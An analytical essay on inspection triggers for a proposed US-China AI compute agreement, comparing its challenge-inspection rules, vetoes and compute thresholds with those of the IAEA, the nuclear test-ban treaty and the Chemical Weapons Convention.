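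### Who can start an inspection

Nuclear inspectors also begin with questions. Under the Additional Protocol, the agreement that gave the IAEA wider powers after its failure in Iraq, the agency normally lets a state explain an inconsistency before requesting access. It can skip this step if a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it may not draw conclusions until the state has had a chance to answer. It can then visit without a vote, after giving at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site that inspectors are already visiting.

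The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not in force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Under Article IV, members should first try to settle a suspicion among themselves, and a member that is questioned has 48 hours to answer. Any member can also request an inspection. The 51-member Executive Council then has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its members must vote in favor. Preparations continue while the Council decides, so that inspectors can arrive within six days of the request.

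Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours.

| Agreement | Time to answer a question | What it takes to inspect | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Additional Protocol | No fixed limit | The agency's own request | 24 hours' notice, sometimes 2 |
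| Test-ban treaty | 48 hours | 30 of 51 votes in favor | Inspectors arrive within 6 days of the request |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 10 days | Fewer than 31 of 41 votes against | Up to 108 hours after inspectors enter the country |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 5 days | Agreement of the United States and China | Within 24 hours of the decision |

A member that abstains helps to block an inspection under the test-ban treaty but helps it go ahead under the chemical convention. This difference matters when many governments would rather not take sides between two powerful states.

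Scher and colleagues based much of their procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but gave governments less time to answer because AI advances quickly. A government with a concern notifies the other government, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the concerned government can ask the agreement's Executive Council for help or for a challenge inspection. Once the council approves an inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Both governments must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

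The draft has no deadline for the council's own decision, so the suspect could finish a run while the council debated. A limit like the test ban's 96 hours would be easy to add.

### When the suspect has a veto

A more serious problem is that the council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and approves inspections by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each can also veto the decisions of the agreement's technical body, including an order to pause a training run. These vetoes probably make the draft easier for both countries to sign, but they weaken it most against the two states with the most computing power.

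A veto matters less at declared sites, where inspectors would be present continuously without a vote. Challenge inspections are mainly for undeclared sites. If the suspected country blocks one, the other country can still rely on its spies and satellites, and the draft lets any member take "protective actions" against a violator on credible evidence. These can go as far as cyberattacks and military strikes, though they should be a last resort. Because the council reviews them only afterward, a country that could veto an inspection couldn't veto an airstrike, which might push a frightened rival to skip the intermediate responses.

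One remedy is a default response, which takes effect unless enough members vote to stop it. The 2015 Iran deal included one. If a participant reported a serious breach to the UN Security Council, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so states friendly to Iran could not use their own vetoes to block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. But a default response still depends on states being willing to carry it out, and Russia and China refused to recognize the sanctions.

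In an AI agreement, chip deliveries to a country could stop automatically if it refused an inspection, and resume once it let inspectors in. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar rule for declared sites. If the technical body can't confirm that chips are doing permitted work, their owner has to turn them off. But a council member could probably veto that finding too.

Refusing an inspection is also evidence of a violation. In the earlier example, the chance of a violation was 17% after one early sign. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of violators would refuse an inspection, but only 10% of innocent states would, perhaps to protect military secrets. A refusal then raises the chance to about 56%, which is enough to justify withholding chips for a while but far from enough to justify a strike. A state that refuses may also leave the treaty. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded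 access to two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Default responses also make false accusations more powerful. If alleging a violation were enough to stop a rival's training run, companies and governments would be tempted to make false allegations. An automatic pause should therefore require a finding by inspectors, and an accusation alone should lead only to questions or an inspection. Under the test-ban treaty, if a state's request for an inspection is abusive, the council can require the state to pay the costs and can suspend its right to request more.

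Even with a favorable default, states may not request inspections. In the chemical convention's first 25 years, no state requested a challenge inspection. Publicly accusing another country strains diplomatic relations, and an inspection that found no violation would embarrass the accuser. Routine inspections, chosen partly at random, avoid this problem because no country has to accuse another.

### Accusations that expose their source

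To win a vote, an accuser usually has to show the evidence for its suspicion. A satellite image may reveal how good the accuser's cameras are, and a detailed account of a secret training run may identify the employee who described it. The test-ban treaty limits this problem by basing inspection requests on its own monitoring network and on technical means such as satellites. The same restriction for AI would exclude important evidence, because an employee may be the only source who knows what the chips in an ordinary-looking building are doing.

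The draft by Scher and colleagues gives whistleblowers confidential channels, protection from retaliation and a right to asylum. It also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to both the United States and China. The body must protect informants' names, but if only five people knew about a hidden cluster, the details of the report could still reveal who the informant was. An informant in either country would be safer if the body could withhold details from the suspected government until inspectors had arrived.

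Governments can also use secret information to decide where to look, then find evidence they can show. A tip about a building might lead analysts to examine its electricity use or chip deliveries, which they could then cite in a request for access. This protects the source but takes more time. The IAEA's access at 24 hours' notice helps because the agency doesn't have to persuade a council first.

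### Staying just below the line

If a trigger is fixed, a cheat can work out how much it can get away with. A developer could stop just short of a compute threshold, divide its chips among small clusters, or answer each question well enough to delay an inspection. A cheat could also exploit the cap on inspections. If a country had 200 suspicious sites and only one contained a forbidden project, inspecting 20 sites at random would have a 10% chance of including that one.

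Some of these gaps are easy to narrow. The EU counts a model's total training compute, so developers can't avoid the threshold by splitting one run into several stages, and the Commission can apply the same classification to a model below the threshold. An agreement could likewise allow an inspection based on several weak signs, provided they were independent, and reserve some inspections for sites that had shown no signs. Cheaters would then be less sure what would trigger an inspection. Governments would have to accept some inspections without a specific reason, which states with military data centers may resist.

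Thresholds also need regular review as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that an expert panel meet regularly to revise them. It would use capability tests to adjust the compute threshold, but not as the main trigger, because tests can miss unknown dangers. If a new model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier one, the panel could lower the threshold. The paper recommends a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

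The EU's threshold shows why a duty to review is not enough. The Commission must update the threshold "when necessary", but the law sets no date, and by April 2026 critics were already calling the figure outdated. Once the Commission decides to act, it can change the figure without a new law. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if they extend the period.

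Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it, so if the United States and China disagree, the old threshold returns. An agreement could instead lower the threshold on a fixed schedule unless the council voted to keep it. Deadlock would then produce a stricter rule instead of an outdated one, and members who wanted a looser limit would have to show that it was safe. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely, so the schedule could still lower the threshold too slowly or too quickly. The panel would therefore also need the power to lower it faster than planned.
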